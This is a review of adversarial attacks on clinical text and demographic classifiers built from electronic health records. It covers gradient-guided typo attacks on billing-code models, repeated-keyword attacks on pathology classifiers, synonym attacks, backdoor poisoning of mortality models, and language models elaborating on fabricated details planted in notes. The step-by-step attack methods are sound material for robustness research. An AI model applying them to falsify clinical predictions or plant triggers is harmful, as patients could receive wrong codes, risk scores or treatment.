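# Adversarial attacks on clinical text and demographic classifiers in health records: risks to safety, privacy and fairness

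## What are these classifiers, and what counts as an attack on them?

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's digital file on a patient. Some of it is coded data, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and prescriptions, and the rest is free text typed by doctors and nurses. Hospitals and researchers use that free text to train text classifiers, which are programs that give a piece of writing a label or a score, such as a billing code or the risk that the patient will die. Classifiers can also estimate a patient's race, sex or age from the wording of a note. An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to its input text or training data that makes it return a wrong answer, and sometimes altering a few words is enough.

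### Health records and the labels people want from them

Most of the experiments in this field use records from one hospital. MIMIC is a collection of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, de-identified by removing or replacing names, dates and other identifiers. It began with intensive care and now also includes patients who came through the emergency department. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the latest generation, which includes the patient's age and sex, moves between wards, laboratory results, drugs ordered and given, up to 39 billed diagnoses, and clinical notes (the free text that clinicians write about a patient) for each hospital stay. Version 3.0 covers 364,627 people and 546,028 hospital stays, according to PhysioNet, the site that distributes the database. To get access,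 researchers must take a training course and sign an agreement that forbids them to try to re-identify anyone.

The notes come in a separate release, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), which contains 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports. A discharge summary is a long narrative written at the end of a hospital stay, with sections for the chief complaint, history, course of treatment and final diagnoses. Anyone who wants nursing notes has to use the older MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012.

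A short invented note will serve as the example from here on:

> 58-year-old woman admitted with fever and productive cough. History of type 2 diabetes. Chest X-ray shows right lower lobe pneumonia. Started on ceftriaxone. Husband at bedside.

A billing classifier should return one code for the pneumonia and one for the diabetes. It chooses from the American diagnosis list, ICD-10-CM, which has over 70,000 codes, according to Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*. They also caution that the mix of codes varies between hospitals, so a score on MIMIC may not carry over to another hospital.

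Other classifiers predict what will happen next. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) describes models that predict a patient's eventual diagnoses, procedures, length of stay and death in hospital. The researchers cut MIMIC-III discharge summaries down to the sections a doctor would have at admission, which left 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. About 10% of the patients died in hospital. Billing codes mostly restate diseases that the text names, whereas a mortality model has to infer an outcome from symptoms and history. The researchers therefore had to filter out phrases that revealed the outcome, such as "patient deceased". Similar classifiers sort pathology reports by type of cancer.

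A demographic-attribute classifier predicts a trait such as race, sex, age or neighbourhood. The coded part of a health record usually has a field for sex and often one for race, but these classifiers still have several uses. One is auditing for bias. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, trained models to predict race from nursing notes after removing every explicit mention of it. If such a model succeeds, the notes must differ by race in some other way, and any clinical model trained on them could pick up the difference. The same experiment tests whether the redaction worked. Health systems can also use a classifier's estimates to fill gaps in their race data and compare the care that different groups receive. An insurer or data broker who held notes without the demographic fields could use the same model to profile people by traits they never disclosed.

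### From words to numbers

A classifier works on numbers, so the text must first be converted into them. The simplest method gives each word in the vocabulary a position in a list and records there whether, or how often, the word occurs in the note. In *What's in a Note?*, Boag, Doss and colleagues built a vocabulary of 17,025 words from the twenty most distinctive words of each MIMIC-III note, and set a word's position to "on" if it appeared in any of the patient's notes. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights.

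In their weights for predicting sex, "woman" counts 0.9051 towards female and "husband" 0.7004, so together they give the example note a score of about 1.61 towards female. Changing "husband" to "wife", which counts 0.9953 towards male, makes the sum 0.9051 − 0.9953, or about −0.09. The prediction becomes male, although the note still describes the patient as a woman. This is a simplified calculation, because the full model also adds a constant and the weights of all the other words. But it shows how changing one word can change the prediction even when another word makes the patient's sex clear to any human reader.

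Word counts also ignore word order, so "fever present, no pneumonia" and "no fever, pneumonia present" get the same numbers because they contain the same four words. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, takes order into account. It first breaks text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rare drug names and misspelt words into fragments. Each piece starts as a list of numbers, which successive layers of the model adjust to reflect the pieces around it. "Pneumonia" therefore gets different numbers after "no" than after "shows".

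BERT first learns general patterns from a large body of unlabelled text, and developers then train it further on a specific task, which is called fine-tuning. In *ClinicalBERT*, Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019) repeated the general stage on clinical notes, because the original model had learned from Wikipedia and books. They then fine-tuned the result to predict whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days. Context makes such models better at reasoning from a note, but their reliance on word fragments makes them vulnerable to typing errors. An error that a nurse would hardly notice can replace one familiar fragment with several unfamiliar ones.

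Length also matters because many BERT-type models accept at most 512 word pieces. Van Aken's group cut off the rest of the note, so nothing after the cut could affect the prediction. Adam and colleagues ran their model on each nursing note separately and labelled a patient Black if the model predicted so for any note, so one altered note could decide the label for the whole stay.

General-purpose language models need no task-specific training. *BRIDGE* (2025), a set of tests for such models on clinical text, includes the MIMIC-III mortality task as a written instruction with two permitted answers, yes and no.

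### Adversarial examples and other attacks

Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the original text and *E*(*x*) the set of texts that the permitted edits can produce from *x*. Let *h* be the label that a competent reader would give, which for clinical notes means a trained coder or a clinician. A text *x′* in *E*(*x*) is an adversarial example if

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*), while *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*).

The "wife" version of the example note meets this definition if the permitted edits include swapping one word, because the toy classifier changes its answer from female to male while a competent reader answers "female" both times. If someone instead rewrites the X-ray sentence to say that the lungs are clear, a billing classifier that drops the pneumonia code is correct about the new text. That edit falsifies the record, which may be worse for the patient, but the classifier is not at fault.

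What counts as an attack depends on which edits are permitted. An attacker can make every pixel of an image imperceptibly brighter, but even the smallest edit to text changes a whole character. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, names this as one of the main difficulties of attacking text, along with the need to preserve meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an early attack on news classifiers, allowed changes to at most 10% of an article's characters and ruled out any change that produced another real word. When it swapped whole words, in film reviews, it required a near-synonym with the same part of speech. Crowd workers who sorted the news articles by topic had a median accuracy of 87.49% on clean text and 85.71% on altered text.

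Small edits change the meaning of clinical text more easily than that of news. Two character edits turn "hypotension" into "hypertension", and an extra zero can make a safe dose dangerous. Limiting the number of edited characters therefore does little to ensure that a clinical note keeps its meaning, and only someone with medical training can check whether it has.

An evasion attack alters the input to a model that is already in use. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the model learns something false. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) applies this division to medical systems and adds privacy attacks, which aim to extract information about the training data. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. For example, an attacker might add notes to the training set that contain an odd phrase and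 are all labelled "survived". The trained model would then perform normally on ordinary notes but predict survival whenever the phrase appeared. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) singles out mortality prediction as a task where this would be especially alarming. NIST notes that the attacker needs access to both the training data and the later input.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate which edit will do the most damage. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the model's design but not its parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

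Finally, an attack may be targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, or untargeted, where any wrong answer will do. The two are the same for a yes-or-no question such as mortality. For billing, making a classifier return a specific, better-paid code out of 70,000 is much harder than making it miss the pneumonia code.

### Attacks, accidents and tests

Errors in clinical notes can be accidental or deliberate. Clinicians work fast, and their notes are full of abbreviations and typing errors. Developers can prepare a model for this accidental noise. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) describes a coding system whose developers trained it first on the official definitions of 74,260 codes and then on real notes, errors included. An attacker's misspelling may look just like a clinician's, but the attacker searched for one that makes the classifier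 fail. A classifier can cope with thousands of ordinary typing errors and still fail on that one, so good results on messy notes are weak evidence that it resists attack. A successful attack in a laboratory also does not show how often a hospital's classifier will err by accident.

Researchers also alter notes to test what a model relies on, with no intent to deceive. A counterfactual edit changes one stated trait of the patient and leaves the rest of the note as it was. For example, a researcher might change "woman" to "man" and see whether the predicted risk of death changes. If it does, the model is using the patient's sex, and the researcher then has to ask whether there is a medical justification for that. The same edit changes the correct answer for a classifier that predicts the patient's sex, so that classifier should change its prediction.

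Some probes closely resemble attacks. Adam and colleagues took an excerpt about arranging a family meeting from a Black patient's nursing note and added a few words from a White patient's note describing the family as "loving and caring". Their model changed its prediction from Black to White. They call the result an adversarial example, and it fits the formal definition because the added words would tell a human reader nothing about race. But their purpose was to show that the model had learned to associate praise for a patient's family with White patients. The experiment was not designed to test whether anybody would make such an edit to deceive.

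### How to read the scores

Three measures come up often. The first is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might give risks of death of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who died, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model ranks the patient who died higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

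AUC needs no cut-off, but a hospital that wants an alarm has to choose one. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags two patients, one of whom died. Precision, the share of flagged patients who died, and recall, the share of deaths that the model flagged, are both 0.5. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is also 0.5. The AUC for the same five predictions is 0.83.

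Gaps like this occur in real systems. *A Multimodal Transformer* (2022) reports that a mortality model using only MIMIC-III notes reached an AUC of 0.851 and an F1 of 0.382. When the researchers trained only the final layer, the AUC was 0.731 and the F1 was zero, so the model ranked patients better than chance but correctly flagged none of those who died. Accuracy would be even more misleading, because with a death rate of 10%, a program that always predicts survival is right 90% of the time.

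Researchers often pool a classifier's decisions on all billing codes into one "micro" F1, which common codes dominate. Yock and colleagues therefore scored common and rare codes separately on 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. PLM-ICD, a trained classifier of the BERT type, scored 0.656 on common codes and 0.227 on rare ones. A system that runs the language model Claude Opus 4.6 through a fixed series of steps scored much higher on rare codes (0.560) and slightly lower on common ones (0.607). Billing classifiers therefore make many errors even without an attacker, and those errors are unevenly spread.

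Attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that an attack turns wrong. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 notes right and an attack makes it get 60 of those 80 wrong, the success rate is 75% and accuracy falls to 20%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing what edits were permitted. Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled their news classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 0.9 confidence, but they had white-box access and could alter up to a tenth of the characters. A black-box attack that changes one word might worry a hospital more, even if its success rate is lower.

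### Inferring a trait and naming a patient

Attribute inference means working out a trait that the record does not state or that somebody has removed. Deleting "woman" from the example still leaves "husband at bedside", which points to the patient's sex. *How to Keep Text Private?* (Sousa and Kern, 2022) notes more generally that a reader or a model can sometimes still infer a removed private detail from the surrounding text. NIST uses the term more narrowly, for inferring sensitive traits of people in a model's training data.

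In a linkage attack, someone matches a de-identified record to a named person using traits that also appear in another dataset. HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, has a Safe Harbor provision, set out in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*. It lets a hospital treat a record as de-identified once the hospital has removed eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most places smaller than a state, and has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The eighteen do not include race or sex, and the rule restricts only ages above 89, so an age of 58 can stay in the record.

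The example note would pass almost unchanged, and a model could then infer a good deal about this woman without anyone learning who she is. Identifying her may require only a second dataset with enough matching details, not a classifier. An inferred trait can add to the risk of identification if it serves as one of those details.

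## How can a few altered words change a classifier's reading of a note?

An attacker has to choose which words to alter and what to replace them with. Researchers have tried misspelling words, inserting keywords and substituting synonyms, and each method exploits some aspect of how a model turns text into numbers. Most of the detailed experiments on clinical text date from 2018 to 2022. Newer classifiers have since surpassed the ones attacked, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the mechanisms are easiest to see in these older, simpler models.

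### Typos in the right places

*How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019) introduced Clinical-Attacker, a program that rewrites MIMIC-III notes to mislead models that infer diseases from them. It works with or without access to the model's internals. Most earlier attacks had targeted models that choose only one label, whereas diagnosis models give each note several. In experiments, Clinical-Attacker easily changed the models' predictions.

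The next year, Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, tested how much ordinary-looking typing errors could disrupt a classifier that assigns billing codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The codes came from ICD-9, the predecessor of today's list, and the study kept only the 50 most common. They argued that an attack would be too easy with all 8,921 codes in the data, because a model may recognise a rare code by a few keywords that an attacker could add or delete.

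The classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides a set of small pattern detectors, called filters, along the text. Each filter covers a few adjacent words at a time. In a step called max pooling, the network then keeps only each filter's strongest match in the document.

Raja and Tuwani measured top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-ranked codes that are correct. On unaltered summaries it was 0.62, or about three correct codes out of five.

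Their attack is white-box and relies on gradients. Let *w*ᵢ be the list of numbers that represents the *i*-th word, and let *L* be the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct codes. The gradient *g*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂*w*ᵢ measures how steeply the loss changes when the numbers for that word change slightly. A large gradient marks a word to which the prediction is sensitive. The attack then runs in a loop:

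1. Compute the gradient for every word and pick the word with the largest one.
2. Generate all the possible typos of that word. These insert a character ("hike" becomes "hlike"), delete one ("hke"), swap two ("hkie") or replace one with a neighbouring key ("hoke").
3. Run the classifier on each version of the summary and keep the typo that gives the lowest top-5 precision.
4. Repeat with a different word until the budget of typos runs out.

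For comparison, Raja and Tuwani also ran a version that picked words at random. On 1,725 discharge summaries, top-5 precision fell as follows:

| How the words were picked | No typos | 10 typos | 20 typos | 30 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

The average summary had about 1,400 words, so 30 typos affected roughly 2% of them. Typos in words chosen using the gradient cut the number of correct codes in the top five from 3.1 to 1.9, while the same number in random words cut it to 2.8. Raja and Tuwani read the random results as a sign that the model tolerates ordinary noise fairly well, though they did not test more than 30 errors. The random test was still harsher than real accidents, because the program kept the most damaging typo for each word.

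The exact typo usually makes little difference to this model. Before training, Raja and Tuwani replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training documents with a single placeholder, "UNK", for unknown. A misspelling becomes UNK too, unless it also appeared at least three times, so the model receives the same numbers for it as for any other unknown word.

One example concerns a patient with a tracheostomy, an opening that surgeons make in the windpipe, often so that a machine can help the patient breathe. The attack changed "tracheostomy" to "tacheostomy" in two places. A nurse would probably read past the error, but the model no longer recognised the word. After ten typos in all, top-5 precision for this summary fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The model replaced the correct codes for mechanical ventilation and for lines placed in a vein and an artery with incorrect codes for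 fluid around the lungs and two kinds of anaemia.

Max pooling probably explains why the attack misspelled the word twice. The network keeps the strongest match from anywhere in the document, so a single intact "tracheostomy" could preserve much of the signal. Repetition would also help explain why random typos had so little effect. A discharge summary tends to mention important facts several times, and 30 random errors among 1,400 words will seldom hit every mention.

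The attack could have been stronger, since in a few summaries it raised the precision, in one case from 0.2 to 0.8. A large gradient shows that the model is sensitive to a word, but not whether a typo will raise or lower the loss. Turning word *i* into UNK changes the loss by approximately *g*ᵢ · (*u* − *w*ᵢ), where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for the word, and *u* and *w*ᵢ are the lists of numbers that represent UNK and the word. This product can be negative. For example, if the gradient is (3, 0) and the typo shifts the word's numbers by (−1, 2), the estimated change is 3 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −3, and the prediction improves. HotFlip, the earlier attack on news classifiers, avoids much of this problem because it estimates the effect of each specific replacement. Raja and Tuwani wrote that they could have modified their program to rule out such improvements but ran out of time.

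In other respects the set-up favoured the attacker, who could see the model's gradients and had the correct codes, which were needed to calculate the score. Computing power was less of an obstacle, since a run over all the summaries took 8 to 16 hours on a single graphics card, or roughly 17 to 33 seconds per summary.

### Adding a keyword

An attacker who cannot see the gradients may still be able to guess which words matter. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2022) used only the class names to attack a classifier that sorts pathology reports by the site of the cancer. The data were 6,360 reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US research collection, in 25 classes such as breast, lung and kidney. The classifier, again a CNN with max pooling, had a micro F1 of 0.962 on the 1,272 reports held back for testing.

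Adding the word "breast" three times at the end of every report cut the micro F1 score to 0.234. Each report has exactly one correct class, so micro F1 equals accuracy here. The number of correctly classified reports fell from 1,224 to 297. Adding the word once lowered the score to 0.800, and adding it five or twenty times lowered it to 0.149.

This pattern arises because the network's filters were three, four and five words wide, and max pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response. If a filter has learned to respond to "breast", three copies in a row can trigger it more strongly than anything in the genuine report. The evidence for lung cancer is still in the report, but the three extra words outweigh it. Five copies fill even the widest filter. Any more only repeat runs of words that the filters have already scored, so twenty copies do no more damage than five.

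Scattering the words weakened the attack. Three copies of "breast" at random places left the score at 0.719, and twenty copies cut it only to 0.405. With twenty copies, the network assigned 878 of the 1,272 reports to breast cancer, up from 134 before the attack. The attack is therefore targeted, since the attacker selects the wrong answer by choosing which word to insert.

The effect also depended on which word was added. Three copies of "sarcoma" at the end reduced the score to 0.759, and three of "lymphoma" reduced it to 0.793. Breast cancer is one of the largest classes in the data, and Fatehi and colleagues conclude that the network had become biased towards the names of common classes. The result was similar for two-term names such as "bile duct" and "head and neck", where one word had almost no effect and the other, usually the more frequent one in the reports, lowered the score.

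They also edited words already in the reports. Scrambling the letters of "breast", "sarcoma", "leukemia" and "lymphoma" wherever they appeared reduced the score only to 0.923. All four methods of scrambling gave the same result, because every misspelling became an unknown word, as "tacheostomy" did. Replacing all 25 class names with "breast" reduced the score to 0.377. But a report that names the wrong organ is a falsified record, so this result is weaker evidence of a fault in the classifier than the result from the three stray words at the end.

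To defend against these attacks, Fatehi and colleagues then removed all the class names from the training reports and retrained the network. The new network scored 0.954 on unaltered reports, less than a point below the original, and between 0.954 and 0.958 when they repeated the attacks, so the defence appears to have been completely successful.

The test was close to circular, though, because the researchers attacked the new network only with the class names they had just filtered out. A network that has never seen "breast" in training cannot have learned to associate it with a class, so adding the word was bound to fail. The researchers did not test an attacker who knew about the filter and chose different words.

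Such an attacker would have many words to choose from. The new network still sorted 95% of the reports correctly without any class names, so it must have been relying on other words, perhaps "mastectomy" for breast cancer or "lobectomy" for lung cancer. Three copies of one of those might work just as well. Fatehi and colleagues mention that other techniques could select further words to filter. But removing the class names did little harm to accuracy because the reports contained so much other evidence, and each further round of filtering would remove some of that evidence.

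### Synonyms found by trial and error

Synonym attacks try to keep the text fluent, whereas typos and stray keywords can look odd. The best-known synonym attack is TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced for general text such as reviews and news. It is a black-box attack, but it requires the model's confidence score as well as its answer.

TextFooler begins by deleting one word at a time and recording how far the classifier's confidence falls. Suppose a billing classifier gives the pneumonia code a confidence of 0.90 for the example note about the 58-year-old woman. Deleting "pneumonia" might lower that to 0.35 and deleting "cough" to 0.84, while deleting "husband" might leave it at 0.90. TextFooler would then try to replace "pneumonia" first and "cough" second. It skips very common words such as "the" because changing them tends to spoil the grammar.

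For each important word, TextFooler finds the words with the most similar numerical representations and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each candidate in the text and rejects any version that a second language model scores as too different in meaning from the original. It continues down the list of important words until the prediction changes or the candidates run out. *Exploiting vulnerabilities of machine learning models in medical text* (Maulana, Basuki and Wardhana, 2025) reports that TextFooler has cut models' accuracy to about 10% by changing only 20% of the words.

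Deleting words one by one takes a query for each word, so a 1,400-word discharge summary would need well over a thousand queries before the first replacement. A hospital might notice or prevent that many queries. The attack needs far fewer on a short text.

General-purpose synonyms are also a poor fit for medicine, where "fever" and "pyrexia" are interchangeable but many other near-synonyms are not. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) presents a black-box attack designed for biomedical text. The attack replaces medical terms, such as drug and disease names, with specialist synonyms. For other words, it hides the word and uses BERT to find a replacement that fits the gap. It can also vary spellings and replace numbers, although changing a number in a clinical note can easily change the facts.

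Mondal tested the attack on two collections of texts about the side effects of drugs, one from Twitter. The six target models included BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, two medical versions of BERT. The attack was stronger than earlier methods, including TextFooler, and produced more fluent text. Fatehi and colleagues object that the classifiers had only two classes, and that the texts were short and clean compared with real clinical notes.

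### How BERT-type medical models fared

A BERT-type model splits a misspelt word such as "tacheostomy" into fragments instead of replacing it with a single UNK placeholder, so it can still get some information from the word. Raja and Tuwani predicted that this would not be enough, because the fragments come from a standard dictionary and typos disrupt them too.

A year later, Moradi and Samwald (2021) ran the broadest test of that prediction in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, attacking four BERT-type models on five tasks. Two tasks used pairs of clinical sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other in the first task, and rate how similar the two are in the second. The other three tasks used abstracts of research articles. The attacks used HotFlip, TextFooler and two other programs, DeepWordBug,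 which makes typos, and TextBugger, which makes typos or swaps words.

| Model | Average score on clean text | After typo attacks | After word-swap attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 87.4 | 66.5 | 68.4 |
| SciBERT | 87.1 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 88.9 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 87.6 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

The scores are averages of different measures, such as accuracy and F1, so only the size of the drop means much. Scores fell by about 21 points for typos and 19 for word swaps, and the drop was nearly the same for every model. Moradi and Samwald suggest that typos did more harm because they produce fragments that rarely appeared in training. In one example, BioBERT had to identify what a sentence about a drug trial described. It failed after the attack misspelt a few words, turning "placebo" into "plaecbo" and "received" into "recieved".

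Training on clinical notes helped a little. Bio-ClinicalBERT, which had trained on two million MIMIC-III notes, scored highest under attack on both clinical tasks. But typo attacks still lowered its score by about 17 points on average on the task of deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Together, the four models had their largest drops on the simplest task, classifying sentences from research abstracts by their role, such as "methods" or "results", where typos lowered their scores by 25 points.

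Access to a model's internals helped attackers less than one might expect. On the sentence-inference task, HotFlip, which uses gradients, lowered Bio-ClinicalBERT's score by 19.3 points, while DeepWordBug, which does not, lowered it by 14.7. On another task, TextBugger's typos lowered the same model's score more in the black-box version (22.2 points) than in the white-box one (15.8). An attacker who can only submit text and read the confidence scores could therefore do most of the same harm.

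These figures may not carry over to full clinical notes, because the texts were single sentences, pairs of sentences or short passages, which lack the repetition of a full note. Some of the word swaps also changed the meaning. Moradi and Samwald took their replacements from numerical representations that place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and such words are not always synonyms. In one example, the original pair of sentences describes a heart tracing with "ST elevation" and concludes that the patient has an "acute" heart attack. The attack changed "elevation" to "increase" and "acute" to "severe", and BioBERT no longer classified the conclusion as following from the description. A cardiologist might well agree with the new classification, because a tracing can show that a heart attack is under way without showing that it is severe. Part of the 19-point drop may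 therefore come from swaps that changed the correct answer rather than from model errors.

### Attacks on codes and measurements

Some risk models use only the coded part of the record, and researchers have attacked those as well. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, targeted a model that predicts death in hospital from 19 vital signs and laboratory values over 48 hours. By changing 3% of the values, or about 27 out of 912, they turned a prediction of survival into one of death for more than half of the patients. No value moved by more than 15% of its range. They wanted to find the measurements, such as sodium and creatinine, where an error would matter most. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, swapped diagnosis codes in insurance-claim histories without access to the models' internals. With at most five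 swaps per patient, each for a code in the same category, they overturned correct predictions for 11.8% to 15.3% of all test patients, depending on the disease, compared with about 1% for random swaps. In one case, three swaps lowered a patient's predicted risk of heart failure from 0.70 to 0.33, although one of them only replaced lower back pain with a neck complaint. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, added, removed and replaced codes to disrupt models that rank patients by how soon they will develop acute kidney injury. Before the attack, one model ranked 71% of comparable pairs correctly in a group of 3,549 patients. After the whole group's records were altered, it ranked only 8% correctly, which is close to a complete reversal. This is a worst case, since the attacker needs access to everyone's record and must already know the true order.

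### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer models cope better with random noise. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a stress test of small decision models that corrupted 20% of the characters in each text. This is far more than Raja and Tuwani's 30 typos and leaves the text barely readable. Yet a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed its answer on at most 3% of triage vignettes, short cases used to decide how urgently a patient needs care. It changed 28% of its answers on sentence pairs that test logical inference. The researchers attribute the difference to redundancy, since enough of the clinical clues survive the corruption. Across all three kinds of text in the test, the same corruption changed 16% of this model's decisions and 6% of those of a model with nine billion parameters.

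However, these typos were random, and random typos did little harm even to a CNN in Raja and Tuwani's experiment. The new results therefore do not measure resistance to a deliberate attack.

Maulana and colleagues used TextFooler to deliberately attack three kinds of classifier that sort descriptions of lung problems into eight categories. All three were 99.98% accurate on unaltered text. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time against a medical version of BERT, 28.73% against a traditional machine-learning model, and 5.21% against a "stack" that combines the outputs of three traditional models. The medical BERT, the most advanced of the three at processing language, was the easiest to fool, which could not have been predicted from its accuracy on unaltered text.

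It is doubtful how far that ranking applies to hospitals. The texts are first-person complaints, and many contain random, meaningless words. One describes "a lung that is anticeremonial healthy". Near-perfect accuracy on such texts suggests that a few phrases identify each category. If so, an attack only has to remove those phrases. Clinicians' notes are longer and harder to classify.

Meanwhile, the attacks have improved. TextFooler chooses one replacement at a time and never revises an earlier choice. BeamAttack keeps several partly altered versions of a text and develops each of them further, so it can find combinations of changes that a one-step-at-a-time search would miss. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extended the method so that it can also delete words or leave a word alone, which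 helps it find smaller edits. The extended version succeeded more than 99% of the time against classifiers that detect misinformation, including one trained on adversarial examples. Results on biomedical text are more mixed. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), attacks on a classifier of research articles still succeeded about 20% of the time after the most effective protective training.

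None of these four recent studies tested deliberate edits on a current billing or mortality classifier that reads complete hospital notes. The nearest evidence is still Moradi and Samwald's 2021 test of BERT-type models on short texts. A full note gives a classifier more repeated evidence, but it also gives an attacker many more words to choose from. The published experiments do not show which matters more.

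## Are large language models that read patient records also vulnerable?

The hospital's software sends a general-purpose language model a written instruction along with the patient's note, and the model writes an answer. An attacker still has to change something the model reads, but the changes that cause harm are different from those that work against a classifier.

If someone misspells "pneumonia" in the example note about the 58-year-old woman, the network that Raja and Tuwani attacked would treat it as an unknown word and might drop the code. A large language model will usually interpret the word correctly because it was trained on so much badly typed text. If someone adds "positive Halvorsen sign", an invented examination finding, the older network's codes would probably stay the same because it has no pattern for that phrase, but a language model may explain what the sign means and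 suggest a follow-up test. A language model might also act on a sentence addressed to it instead of to a clinician, which would have little effect on the older network.

Free-text answers are harder to score than codes. Some researchers count a failure when the model repeats a false claim, and others when it recommends a dangerous drug, so failure rates from different experiments are not directly comparable.

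### Typos and missing words

Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT, on deliberately damaged text. The main text does not give the models' versions. The researchers added typing errors, swapped words for sound-alikes ("heel" for "heal"), or deleted words. The damage ranged from 10% to 50%, or to 30% for the sound-alikes. The models sorted tweets by sentiment, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about a clinical note.

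In 151 of 270 comparisons with undamaged text, the score improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell by 5% to 50% in 104 comparisons and by more than half in the other 15. The comparisons overlap because the researchers scored each combination of task, model and damage on three or four measures and counted each measure separately.

The results are more reassuring for hospitals when separated by type of text. Twelve of the 15 collapses came from the tweets. On questions about clinical notes, scores held steady or improved in 47 of 54 comparisons and never collapsed. But the published example of a damaged question refers to an accompanying discharge summary. If that summary stayed intact, the model still had all the facts it needed.

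Deleting words did the most harm and was the only change that made scores collapse. When the researchers counted only one measure per combination, scores held up in 17 of 24 cases with sound-alikes, 15 of 24 with typos and 8 of 24 with deletions. A human reader would also struggle with a text that had lost half its important words, so some of the failures with deletions reflect missing information rather than a weakness of the model.

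Garbling words sometimes raised the model's score. The dataset labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer as a disease of the digestive system, but the model classified it as a tumour. After the researchers garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model gave the expected answer. Its original answer was also reasonable, since gallbladder cancer is both. The example shows that a single prominent word can still decide a language model's classification, much as "breast" did for the pathology network.

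As in the other noise tests, the errors were random, so the results are weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

### False statements in clinical language

A false statement can have correct spelling and grammar. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. After doctors checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six language models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the made-up detail.

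Under standard settings, the models failed 66% of the time on average. Adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt lowered the rate to 44%. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did best, failing 53% of the time without the instruction and 23% with it. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, to zero made no significant difference, so the failures were not due only to that randomness.

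In *New Model, Old Risks?*, the same group (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. It adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a far better response to a warning than GPT-4o's.

The drawbacks of a warning are less clear. Every case in the original test contained a false detail, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly. Real notes contain rare diseases and obscure tests that might look just as suspicious, and a tool that keeps flagging them would soon annoy its users.

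The group's next study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, used real records. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group that led the work, describes the design in its announcement, *Can Medical AI Lie?* The researchers took discharge summaries from MIMIC and inserted a single fabricated recommendation. One summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance. The study also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

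Accounts of the study's size differ. The announcement gives nine leading models and more than a million prompts. A *Lancet* commentary, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as does press coverage of the published paper.

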